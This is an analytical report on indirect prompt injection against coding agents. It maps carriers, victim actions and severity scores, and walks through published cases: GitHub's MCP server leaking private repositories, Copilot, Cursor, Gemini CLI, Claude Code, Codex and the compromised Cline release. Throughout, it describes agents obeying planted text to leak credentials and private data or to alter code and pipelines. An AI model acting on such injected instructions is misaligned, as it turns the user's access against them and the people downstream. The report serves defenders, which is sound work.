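# How injected instructions reach AI agents with local tool access: carriers, victim actions and severity scores

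## How text from outside becomes an action on a computer

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content that an AI agent will later read, such as a web page or a bug report, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the agent or the machine it runs on. The damage is usually limited to a bad reply if the agent can only write replies, but it can extend to stolen passwords or altered code if the agent can run commands and edit files. The usual reference for the idea, cited in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) among many others, is a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. It built on earlier work on direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the application.

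### Agents, tool calls and tool servers

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. Software gives the model a task, and the model replies with a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber security agencies list the parts of such a system as a model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Designers intend the system to run without continuous human intervention.

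The most relevant agents here are coding agents, which help programmers. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight of them and found that each had tools to read and change files and tools to run commands in a terminal. Local tool access means the ability to run commands or to read and write files on the machine where the agent runs. That machine may be a developer's laptop or part of a pipeline (also called CI/CD), a set of automated jobs that build, test or review code whenever something happens in a project. An agent in a pipeline often runs with nobody present to answer its questions, which vendors call headless mode.

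A tool call is a request the model writes, giving the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software, not the model, executes the call, so the software is also the natural place for a check. Many coding agents show the user an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one action, before they do something risky. Some also show a trust prompt when the user opens a new folder, to confirm that the user trusts its contents.

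Tools can also come from third parties. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and a tool server is a program that offers tools through it. In the exchange described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the agent's software first asks the server for a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs. The model uses this list to choose a tool, the software sends the call, and the server returns a result. A weather tool, for instance, takes a city and returns the temperature. Text from the server therefore reaches the model both before a call, in the tool descriptions, and after it, in the result.

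The Model Context Protocol project's guide to tool servers that run on the user's own computer warns that its example server, which manages files, runs with the permissions of the user's account and can do anything to files that the user could do by hand. The protocol's specification recommends that developers always let a person refuse a tool call. However, the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), notes that the project itself admits the protocol cannot enforce such principles. The guidance adds that a server the user has already approved can often change what it does without asking for approval again.

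### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Before each step, the agent's software assembles a context, which is everything the model will read before it writes. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this context as including the user's prompts, the conversation so far, and earlier tool calls and their results. These pieces deserve very different amounts of trust, but the software joins them into one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and the same layers of the model process them all. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), nothing in the model's architecture isolates instructions from data.

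Older software had a comparable problem, which developers largely solved by designing systems to keep code and data apart. An equivalent separation has proved hard to build for language models. Developers can put markers around outside text, label it as a tool result, or add a warning that it may contain tricks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such measures as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. A label works only as far as the model has learned to follow it, and the attacker's text competes with the label in the same context.

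Researchers have tried stronger remedies. Some train models to rank instructions by source or to ignore any instructions inside data. Others change how the model represents instructions and data internally, or build the surrounding system so that untrusted data cannot decide which actions follow. These remedies can greatly lower the success rate of attacks. But part of the difficulty is that some tasks require the agent to take direction from outside text. A programmer who asks an agent to fix the bug described in a report wants it to follow the report to some extent, and the agent must judge how far, usually from the text alone.

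### Five stages, with a harmless example

Suppose Mira runs a small public project, a program that prints bus timetables. She keeps it on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The project's folder of files is called its repository, and the people who run the project are its maintainers. Anyone with an account can open an issue, a public thread for reporting a bug or requesting a feature.

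1. Someone writes the content. A stranger opens an issue reporting that the Sunday times are wrong. The last paragraph asks any AI assistant reading the page to add an empty file named after a penguin.
2. The content reaches the agent. Mira asks her coding agent to look at the newest issue and suggest a fix. The agent fetches the issue, and the whole text enters its context, last paragraph included.
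3. The model follows it. It might ignore the odd request or mention it to Mira. In this example it treats the request as part of the job.
4. A tool acts. The model writes a call to its file tool, and the software creates the file. If Mira's settings require approval for new files, she sees a question first.
5. Harm results. Here the harm is a stray file, which Mira deletes.

With a different last paragraph, the same route could lead to her passwords.

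An injection can sit in an agent's context without affecting anything the agent does, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as distinct events. News coverage often treats them as one. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, collected 43 real attacks hidden in GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and replayed them against five models. Only a small, fast model carried out any of them, and it carried out 19%. This may be limited reassurance, because the paper also reports that other researchers have extracted credentials from well-known commercial agents using only pull request titles and issue comments.

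The third stage is also the least stable of the five. Success varies with the attacker's wording and the model, as *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) points out, so a result may not hold after the next model release. The first two stages are always required. The attacker must control some outside data, and the instructions in it must survive any processing before they reach the model's context. The comparison of published cases that follows covers these two stages, which are easier to compare across agents because they depend on how vendors design their products and how people use them.

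### Four questions about a carrier

The carrier, or delivery vector, is the item that brings the injected instructions to the agent, such as an issue, a file, a web page or a tool description. Carriers differ in who can write them, whose agent reads them, whether a person can see the instructions, and whether the agent receives the text as data or as standing instructions.

The first two belong together, as Nakibly and Babo show by contrasting issues with README files. A project's maintainers write the README, the introductory page of its repository, and visitors' agents read it, for example when a programmer asks an assistant to use the project's code. An attack there harms visitors and requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users. Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue, and the maintainers' own agents read it, so the typical victim is the project.

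That reversal lets a stranger use someone else's authority. The maintainers' agents sort new issues, review code and run jobs in pipelines, and they often hold credentials that can change the repository. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges manipulates a more privileged program into doing what they could not do directly. The agent does not always belong to a maintainer, since a programmer from outside the project may also point one at an issue.

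Visibility matters because people and agents can receive different versions of the same item. GitHub turns an author's raw text into a formatted page and leaves out some of it, including comments in HTML, the markup language of web pages. Most agents receive the raw text. Mira could read the whole bus timetable issue on the website and never see the paragraph about the penguin. Nakibly and Babo searched roughly 145 million GitHub items for such hidden text. A person might notice visible instructions, but this helps only if they read the item before the agent does.

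The last question is whether an agent comes across the text during a task or loads it as guidance for every task. A rules file, such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules, is a file in a repository that an agent loads as standing instructions. Programmers use rules files for harmless purposes such as setting a code style. All eight agents that Lee and colleagues examined kept rules files inside the project folder, where an attacker who controls the folder can write them, and seven of the eight loaded the contents without notifying the user. But five of the eight passed the contents of ordinary files to the model only after a further user action, such as an approval.

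Like rules files, tool descriptions reach the model before it calls any tool, so Lee and colleagues class both as direct prompt injection. This report uses "indirect" more broadly and includes both, because the attacker works through content that the agent loads and never addresses the agent as its user.

| Carrier | Who can write it | Whose agent reads it | How it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue or pull request | Anyone with an account, on a public project | Mostly the maintainers' | As data |
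| README | The project's maintainers | Mostly visitors' | As data |
| Rules file | Whoever controls the repository's files | That of anyone who opens the repository with an agent | As standing instructions |
| Web page | Whoever controls the page's content | Any agent that fetches the page | As data |
| Tool description | Whoever controls the tool server | That of anyone who connects the server | With the list of tools, before any call |

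### What the victim has to do

The victim's action is anything the attacked person must do for the chain to work. It falls into four levels.

- **None.** The attacker's own act starts the agent. If Mira's project had an agent that labelled every new issue, the stranger's issue would reach it while she slept.
- **An ordinary request to the agent.** Mira asks her agent to look through the open issues, as she does most mornings. She has not picked out the stranger's issue, and nothing about her request is careless.
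- **Choosing the attacker's item.** The victim clones a repository (copies it to a computer), opens a folder, assigns a particular issue to an agent or installs a tool server. The attacker now has to make the item attractive enough to choose.
- **Approving a prompt.** The victim sees a trust prompt or an approval prompt and accepts it.

Each level generally gives the victim a better chance to stop the attack, but some chains need more than one action, such as cloning a repository and then accepting a trust prompt. Most of these actions help the content reach the agent, at the second stage. An approval prompt for a tool call comes later, between the model's decision and the tool's action, and it protects the user only if it shows what the tool is about to do. For this reason, the MCP specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call.

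An attack on a product with approval prompts may not need approval. Lee and colleagues achieved arbitrary command execution in five of their eight agents, and data theft from across the machine in four, without any user interaction or approval. The level in each case therefore has to come from the published attack chain rather than the product's list of safeguards.

### CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

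Many of the published cases have a CVE, a public identifier for one vulnerability. Many also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by FIRST, a US-based non-profit. The vendor of the affected product usually produces the basic score. Two CVSS fields relate directly to carriers and victims. Attack Vector records how remote the attacker can be, with the values Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) also uses Local when an attacker elsewhere tricks a legitimate user into opening a malicious document. User Interaction records whether somebody other than the attacker must take part. Version 3.1 offers only None and Required. Version 4.0 splits Required into Passive, for limited and involuntary involvement such as viewing an altered web page, and Active, for deliberate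 steps such as accepting a prompt or dismissing a warning. Other things being equal, a flaw scores higher when the attacker can be more remote and when no user has to take part.

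## A GitHub issue read at the user's request: the GitHub MCP server

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, 26 May 2025) describes an attack much like the bus timetable example, except that the victim loses private data. It involves GitHub's official tool server, which lets an agent read repositories, manage issues and open pull requests with the permissions of the user's GitHub account. The victim owns both a public repository and private ones, and has connected an agent to all of them.

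The attacker, who needs only a GitHub account, opens an issue in the public repository whose text contains instructions for an AI agent. Nothing happens until the owner asks the agent to look at the open issues.

For the demonstration, the researchers used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent Anthropic model, in Claude Desktop. They set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories of personal material. After the user made one request about the issues, the agent read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request, which anyone on the internet could read, contained the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. The agent had acted as a confused deputy, reading private files for someone who had no access to them.

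Every step ran through the GitHub tools connected in the demonstration, so the attack leaked data but did not run a command on the owner's computer. But in *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, published that August, GitHub warned that injected instructions reaching an agent in VS Code could expose access tokens and confidential files, or run code without the user's explicit consent.

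### Why the researchers called it architectural

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call their finding a critical vulnerability affecting the GitHub MCP server, but also write that the server's code has no flaw. "Critical" is their own word, not a CVSS rating. The two statements can both be true because the attack uses functions that work as GitHub intended. GitHub lets strangers open issues on public projects, and the server returns those issues to a user who asks for them. The server also lets the same user read private files and open pull requests.

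The danger comes from combining three things in one session: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta". In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his commentary on the disclosure, he wrote that he had worried about users assembling the three by connecting several tool servers. GitHub's server supplied all three by itself. Willison added that he did not know the best fix.

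According to Invariant Labs, a patch to the server could not fix the problem, because it lies in the agent system as a whole. When the server receives a request to read a private file, the request carries valid credentials from the file's owner. The server has no direct way to determine whether the owner or a stranger's issue prompted the request. The software running the agent is better placed to make that distinction, since it handles both the issue text and the later calls.

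The researchers therefore recommended giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs and monitoring it continuously. A rule in the surrounding software could restrict each session to one repository. Invariant Labs sold products for enforcing such rules and for monitoring, which is a reason to read its recommendations with some care, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* judged that tools of this kind were not a complete fix. The one-repository rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack regardless of the model's output, but it would also block legitimate work across repositories.

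A CVE entry normally names a product and its affected versions, but no release introduced or could remove the problem disclosed in May 2025. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) has no entry for that disclosure. Its one advisory concerns a bug in lockdown mode, an optional safeguard that GitHub added later to prevent this attack. When several people shared a server, the bug could make lockdown mode check one user's requests with another user's credentials. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), the bug scores 6.0 and version 1.1.2 fixed it. A company that tracks its exposure only through CVEs would learn of this bug but not of the May 2025 attack.

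### Approval prompts and what the demonstration left unmeasured

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. With that setting, the owner would have had several chances to stop the attack, because reading the private repositories and opening the pull request each took at least one call. An attentive owner might well have questioned why the agent needed private files to answer a question about a public game.

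Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say that many users already choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. They give no figure, but this setting affects how the case should be classed. A user who picks "Always Allow" approves a tool once, perhaps weeks before the attacker writes the issue, without seeing what the agent will later do with it. The chain then requires only an ordinary request from the user, whereas under the default settings it also requires several approvals. DevClass also raised confirmation fatigue, noting that a confirmation prompt protects people only if they check the details each time, which becomes burdensome with heavy use.

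The disclosure shows that the attack can work, but not how often. The researchers report no success rate or number of attempts, no comparison with other models or applications, and no test of whether real users would notice the suspicious calls. They state that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed the attack, but they don't name the detectors.

They also claim that the vulnerability affects any agent that uses the server, regardless of the model. The claim is convincing for the first two stages, because any such agent can receive a stranger's text, but less so for the third. Most of the models that Nakibly and Babo tested carried out none of the replayed attacks. That result is a good reason not to assume that every model would behave as Claude 4 Opus did, although it does not contradict the demonstration, because the replayed attacks had different wording and targets.

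### Two other attacks that waited for a person

GitHub released its Copilot coding agent as a public preview on 19 May 2025, a week before the Invariant disclosure. A maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, and the agent writes the code and opens a pull request. Two days after the release, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that a stranger's issue could lead the agent to add a pipeline job that exposed the repository's secrets.

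Khan's attacker had to write a feature request that a maintainer would want to assign to Copilot. This attack requires more from the victim than Invariant's does, because the maintainer chooses the particular issue and can easily read it first. But reading it gave no protection, since the attacker could change the text in the seconds after the maintainer assigned the issue and before Copilot read it. Copilot then worked from a version the maintainer had not approved.

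Khan regards prompt injection alone as a weakness, not a vulnerability, because the person directing the agent is responsible for checking what it receives. GitHub takes a similar position. Khan thinks the severity changes when the person cannot check, rather than when most people would not bother to. He describes the report as High severity because the only action it required was assigning an issue to Copilot, which is the product's intended use.

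The pipeline had a second fault, which was that GitHub required a person with write access to approve any job that Copilot triggered, but not jobs that somebody else triggered. GitHub closed that route within two days of the report and fixed the timing problem in July. Khan notes that Copilot will still commit a harmful pipeline job if asked to, although an outsider can no longer start it directly. A second, undisclosed vulnerability was still present when he tested it on 2 December 2025.

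In the other case, CVE-2025-54135, the harm occurs on the developer's own computer. It affected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes the attack, which the research group Aim Labs reported to Cursor on 7 July 2025. The carrier was a message in a public channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, which the agent read through a tool server. The agent followed instructions in the message and changed the settings file in which Cursor lists its tool servers. Cursor started newly listed servers immediately, so the attacker could run commands with the developer's permissions.

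Like the GitHub issue, the Slack message had no effect until the agent fetched it. The agent presumably did so because the developer had asked for something that involved Slack. In the GitHub case, a Claude Desktop user with default settings could refuse a suspicious call at the approval step, but in Cursor, according to Abu, the proposed edit took effect before the user could accept or reject it.

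The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), gives a narrower explanation. Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited an existing settings file of this kind, but not before it created a new one. Abu lists the fixed version as 1.3 and the record lists it as 1.3.9, so the later number is safer to rely on. Both report a severity score of 8.6.

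Cursor was able to merge a patch the day after the report because there was a specific behavior to correct, as there was in Khan's case. The two companies fixed the timing of an assignment, the rules for starting a job, and the approval of a file change, without having to make their models immune to injected text. The Invariant attack had no comparable fix, which is probably the best practical explanation of what "architectural" means here.

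### An ordinary request, and what GitHub has changed

Asking an agent to look through open issues is reasonable. In the documentation for the server's June 2026 release, GitHub (2026) promotes it as a way to let AI help sort bug reports and manage issues. Advising users to avoid such requests would amount to advising them not to use the product. The attack still requires the user's request, unlike cases in which a new issue starts the agent by itself. The Stack, reporting on GitHub's guidance for its code editor, likewise described instructions in an issue as taking effect when the user's prompt brings that issue in.

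GitHub has since added several protections, some of which would have helped the owner of the Pac-Man repository more than others. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the version of the server it hosts would scan tool calls involving public repositories and block any that contained exposed secrets, such as access tokens. Users can override the block in most cases. GitHub acknowledged that the scan would not stop leaks of other data. A salary and a plan to move abroad are private but aren't secrets of this kind, so the scan would probably not have blocked the demonstration's pull request.

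GitHub made a second set of changes that December. The server now removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default (GitHub, 2025). This helps when a person and an agent would otherwise see different versions of an issue, but it does little against instructions in visible prose, like those in the demonstration's issue.

The same release introduced lockdown mode, which withholds public-repository content written by people who lack permission to change the code. This addresses the problem much more directly, since the attacker in the Invariant scenario lacks that permission. But most useful bug reports also come from people without it, so lockdown mode withholds those too. DevClass had called a similar proposal "interesting but crude" in its coverage of the original disclosure.

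Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) found in a hands-on test that the server also refused to return issues from a project on which the tester was not a collaborator, including one whose author probably had the required permission. The tester concluded that the mode suits maintainers protecting their own repositories but is a poor fit for people browsing other projects.

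Lockdown mode and read-only mode were both still optional in the June 2026 release. Read-only mode removes the tools for changing anything on GitHub and would have prevented the final pull request. GitHub recommends it for sensitive environments in its practical guide to the server. In the release documentation, GitHub also advises users to grant minimum permissions and keep separate access tokens for different projects, much as Invariant Labs had suggested. Since January 2026, when a user connects with an older type of token, the server has also hidden any tools that the token has no permission to use (GitHub, 2026), but this doesn't reduce the permissions of a token that already has too many.

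The most direct response, Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, came about a year after the disclosure. It revisits the attack and describes a system that labels whatever the agent reads, marking text from a public issue as untrusted and the contents of a private repository as private. Once an agent has read both, a policy stops it from posting publicly, regardless of the model's output. The policy doesn't interrupt work that stays entirely within public or entirely within private repositories, so it is less restrictive than a limit of one repository per session.

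Microsoft worked with GitHub to add the labels to the server as an option. The server only supplies the labels, and separate software handles enforcement, as GitHub notes in its code documentation. Microsoft and GitHub built an experimental version of that enforcement into Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. It covers selected tools from the GitHub server and does not yet cover other tool servers. This fits the original diagnosis that GitHub could not solve the problem in the server alone. Someone who connects a different agent to the same server can turn on the labels, but they provide no protection unless that agent's software acts on them.

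## Issues and pull requests that start an agent automatically

The attack through GitHub's tool server could not start until the repository's owner asked an agent about the open issues. But many projects run an agent in their pipeline whenever an issue or pull request arrives, so the stranger who writes the text also decides when the agent reads it.

### What happens when an issue arrives

GitHub Actions is GitHub's pipeline service. To use it, a maintainer adds a file called a workflow to the repository. The workflow specifies an event, such as a new issue, and the steps to run when it occurs. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents fit into this system.

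Suppose Mira sets up a workflow on her GitHub project that has an agent label each new issue. When a stranger submits an issue, GitHub records an event that contains the issue's title and text, then starts a temporary machine called a runner. One step of the workflow inserts the title and text into a prompt that Mira wrote in advance and passes the prompt to the agent. The agent then works on the runner with whatever tools Mira has allowed.

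The job also needs credentials, which normally include a key for the model provider's service and often a token that lets the job change something on GitHub, such as an issue's labels. Nobody is present to answer approval prompts, so the workflow must specify in advance what the agent may do.

Mira's only decision was to install the workflow. She made it before the attacker wrote anything, so it gave her no chance to notice an attack, and it exposes her to every stranger who opens an issue afterwards. Installation is therefore better treated as a condition that makes a project vulnerable than as an action by the victim, who takes none in this attack. It still matters a great deal, because the person who installs the workflow chooses which events start the agent, who can cause those events, and which tools and credentials the agent gets.

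A stranger's pull request usually comes from a fork, which is the stranger's own copy of the repository. GitHub by default withholds the project's secrets from jobs started by pull requests from forks, though some projects override this. Jobs started by a new issue run with the project's own credentials, so an issue is usually the easier carrier.

### Comment and Control: three products, one exception

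In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three widely used products. Guan developed two of the attacks with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) named the method after "command and control", the security term for the channel through which an attacker directs a compromised machine. In these attacks the channel is GitHub, where the attacker writes the instructions and the stolen credentials come back in a comment, a job log or a proposed code change.

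| Product | Carrier | What started the agent | Credentials exposed | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | The attacker opening the pull request | Anthropic key and GitHub token | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title of an issue and comments on it | The attacker posting them | Gemini key | $1,337 |
| Copilot coding agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | The victim assigning the issue to Copilot | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | $500 |

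Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws, followed instructions injected into a pull request's title and published credentials as if they were one of its findings. Gemini CLI Action, which handles routine work on issues, posted its own key in a public comment. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* notes that neither attack required the victim to do anything.

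Copilot, however, starts work only when somebody assigns an issue to it, so the attacker had to write a request that a maintainer would want to delegate, and then wait. The maintainer could not see the harmful part because GitHub leaves this kind of hidden text out of the formatted page. Khan's earlier attack on Copilot had a similar effect because the attacker changed the issue just after the assignment. In both cases, the need for an assignment delayed the attacker but gave the victim no real opportunity to catch the attack.

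Guan makes the same distinction between the products. Ordinary indirect injection is what Guan calls "reactive", because the attacker plants text and waits for somebody to ask an agent about it. An attack on an automatic workflow is "proactive", with Copilot as a partial exception. Besides being faster, a proactive attack is easier to repeat, because an attacker who can start the agent at will can open another issue if the first injection fails. This matters because the success of prompt injection varies from one attempt to the next.

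### How the three vendors responded

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and asked whether the method could also steal credentials. Guan showed that it could. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that in November the company paid the bounty and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4. Anthropic also blocked one command the attack had used. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle, because the reviewing agent kept far more tools than its job needed.

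Anthropic now warns in its documentation that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve jobs for all outside contributors. If a project follows this advice, an attack that previously needed no victim action needs one approval, and the maintainer can read the pull request before approving. The tool also becomes less useful, because pull requests from strangers most need a security review.

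Google added instructions to Gemini's prompt telling it how to treat such text, but did not change the agent's tools. GitHub had added three extra protections for Copilot's credentials, and Guan bypassed all three. GitHub at first closed the Copilot report as a known issue it could not reproduce. After Guan showed that GitHub had designed Copilot to prevent this leak, the company reopened the report, paid the bounty in March 2026 and classified the problem as an architectural limitation.

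Invariant Labs used "architectural" to describe a danger that no patch to the tool server could remove. Guan also uses the word, but recommends a partial remedy that any project can apply without waiting for a vendor. Projects should list the few tools and secrets an agent may use, Guan argues, because a list of forbidden ones will always miss something. For example, an agent that summarizes issues does not need a token that can change code, and an agent that reviews code may not need to run commands.

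The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of the three companies had issued a CVE or a public advisory when the research appeared. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly still on a vulnerable version and might never find out.

The demonstrations show that each attack worked at least once, but Guan gives no success rates. The default restriction on forks matters most for the Claude case, because it is the only one of the three whose carrier was a pull request. If a project had kept the default, a stranger's pull request would not have had access to any secrets.

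An automatic workflow can leak data from private repositories as well as credentials. In July 2026, the security company Noma reported a flaw in Agentic Workflows, GitHub's product for running agents in pipelines. *GitLost*, by Levi, describes how an outsider could obtain data from an organization's private repositories by posting an issue in one of its public ones. The Invariant demonstration had the same outcome.

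### From a public issue to Google's gemini-cli code

Pipeline credentials are most valuable to an attacker when they allow changes to software that other people install. Pillar Security, an AI security company, showed how this could happen to Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, which has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub.

Google used Gemini to sort incoming issues in several of its repositories. The workflow started whenever anyone opened an issue, and the agent ran in a mode that approved every tool call automatically. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a first test, run live on Google's Draco repository. The test issue led the agent to publish the workflow's Gemini key and Google Cloud credentials in the issue's text. Pillar erased the text at once and reported the leak on 16 April 2026, and Google contained the problem in less than a day.

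Pillar then examined the same workflow in the gemini-cli repository. Google had tried to keep the repository's token away from the agent, but the agent could still reach a copy. An attacker could use that token to start another job with broader permissions, and then change the main version of the code. Those changes could reach everyone who later installed the tool.

Pillar ran this longer chain on a copy of the workflows in its own GitHub organization, not on Google's repository, and loosened the agent's instructions so that it would cooperate. Pillar's test therefore shows that the permissions allowed an attack to get from an issue to the code, but not how often the agent would have obeyed a stranger under Google's original instructions. The Draco test, where Google's own agent did obey, partly fills this gap. Lisichkin argues that the loosened instructions change little, because a prompt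 is not a security boundary and a determined attacker would eventually find wording that worked. This argument seems right for a workflow that anyone can start repeatedly, but it doesn't establish how much effort the attack would take.

Google published an advisory on 24 April with a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. The advisory also covers a separate flaw in how Gemini CLI decides whether to trust a folder. The affected workflow listed the tools the agent could use, but Gemini CLI ignored such lists in automatic-approval mode until version 0.39.1.

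The fix did not work everywhere. Lisichkin's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (2026) re-examined gemini-cli and found that its issue-sorting workflows still set their tool limits in an older format. The current version of Gemini CLI no longer read that format, so the agent could again run any command. An issue filed by a stranger could therefore lead to broad editing rights over a Google Cloud project.

Google explained that this project was a sandbox built only for sorting issues, which limits what an attacker could have gained from it. But the excessive permission came from a setup script that Google also gave to other organizations, whose cloud projects may hold much more. Pillar reported the problem on 11 June. Google introduced the main fixes by 17 June and confirmed them on 14 August. Pillar again worked in a copy with loosened instructions.

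Local tool access matters so much partly because a command can copy a file exactly, whereas an agent that can only repeat what it reads can't be used to steal a long secret reliably. Before discovering that the agent could run commands freely, Lisichkin tried to have the model read a credential of more than 3,000 characters and write it out. The model produced about 900 characters and then lost its place.

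### Novee's tests on the vendors' own repositories

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee had tested each agent in its maker's own repository with its default configuration. Poor setup by inexperienced users therefore does not explain these failures.

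Instructions in a GitHub issue led Claude Code to run commands on the runner, read files the attacker chose and expose GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. Wiz, a cloud security company, credits Novee with reporting the vulnerability and dates Anthropic's advisory to 13 June.

The CVE describes something narrower than the attack at the conference. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Claude Code treated one outside website as approved in advance, including pages an attacker could control, so an agent could send data there without asking anyone. Version 2.1.163 fixed this. The CVE describes a data leak, scored 6.0 (medium), and does not mention running commands. Press coverage called the findings critical, and a security team that looked up only the CVE could easily underestimate them. The CVE also applies outside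 pipelines, wherever Claude Code runs, including on a developer's laptop.

Novee got around Gemini CLI's limits on the agent's commands and stole credentials. Google gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0 and changed how the program handles trust when it runs unattended.

The Codex attack relied on the rules file AGENTS.md. Some workflows run an agent several times in the same folder. If an attacker's instructions got into AGENTS.md during one run, later runs in the same job would load them as project guidance rather than as data, even though no maintainer had accepted a change to the repository.

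OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, but it leaves other projects to protect themselves. Underhill reports the researchers' warning that similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable. This position is defensible because OpenAI cannot rearrange another project's pipeline. However, it depends on maintainers learning that a file designed to hold trusted guidance cannot be trusted once an earlier stage could have written to it.

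*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) attributes all three attacks to failures in how trust passes between parts of the system. These flaws are in the software around the model, so vendors can fix them one by one, as the patches show. The model still tends to follow text in an issue after these fixes, and researchers have kept finding new ways to exploit this. In November 2026, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described another attack chain, from an issue in Codex's issue-labeling workflow toward the package through which users install Codex.

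### Cline: a disclosed flaw and a compromised release

Researchers ran all of those attacks. In February 2026, someone carried out a real one against Cline, an open-source coding agent that developers install from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software.

Cline's maintainers used a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take control of this agent through text in an issue's title, and then reach the credentials Cline used to publish new releases. Wang and colleagues summarize the attack as an injection through an issue, followed by tampering with stored files that the release job later reused. Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and, after several unanswered messages, published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow the same day.

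On 17 February, an unknown person used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the npm package cline. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, without asking the user. The release was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in about eight hours before Cline withdrew it and published a clean version. Cline had tried to cancel its exposed credentials after Khan's disclosure, but one that could publish releases had remained valid.

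Cline removed the vulnerable workflow on the day Khan published, so a thief who used that route almost certainly had the token by then. These dates suggest that the disclosure was not to blame, even though the bad release came after it. An effective cancellation of the token at any time in the following week would have prevented the release.

OpenClaw is not malicious software, but a release that stole passwords could have spread the same way and done users much more harm. The victims were the maintainers, who took no action at the time of the injection, and the users, who installed or updated a program from its official source, in line with normal security advice. Users could be affected without having run an agent on anyone's issue.

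The Cline case also shows that a pipeline attack can matter even at a low success rate, because one success against a project with many users reaches all of them. This makes the replay experiment by Nakibly and Babo less reassuring, even though most models in it resisted every attack.

### How many public workflows are exposed

In a May 2026 study of what they call agentic workflow injection, Wang and colleagues examined how common the weakness is. They collected 13,392 public workflows that use AI components, from 10,792 repositories, and built a program to examine the workflow files without running them.

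The program uses taint analysis, which marks text an outsider can control and tracks where it goes in a system. The marked text included the titles and bodies of issues and pull requests, comments, and details such as branch names. The program reported a workflow if that text could reach an agent's prompt, or could influence a model's output that a later step used to do something sensitive. It then discarded workflows with an effective guard, such as a rule that only maintainers can start the agent. A prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions did not count as a guard.

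The program flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed them by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or about 3.7% of the collection. Outsiders had already reported 153 of these, which the maintainers had not fixed, and the other 343 were new. Issue titles or bodies were a source of the attacker's text in 86.5% of the 496, and pull request titles or bodies in 10.1%.

"Exploitable" here means the reviewers found an open path under the study's assumptions. They did not attack the 496 workflows, and they acknowledge that missing secrets, failed jobs or a project's own policies could block some paths. The researchers also checked 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised and found 13 real cases that their program had missed.

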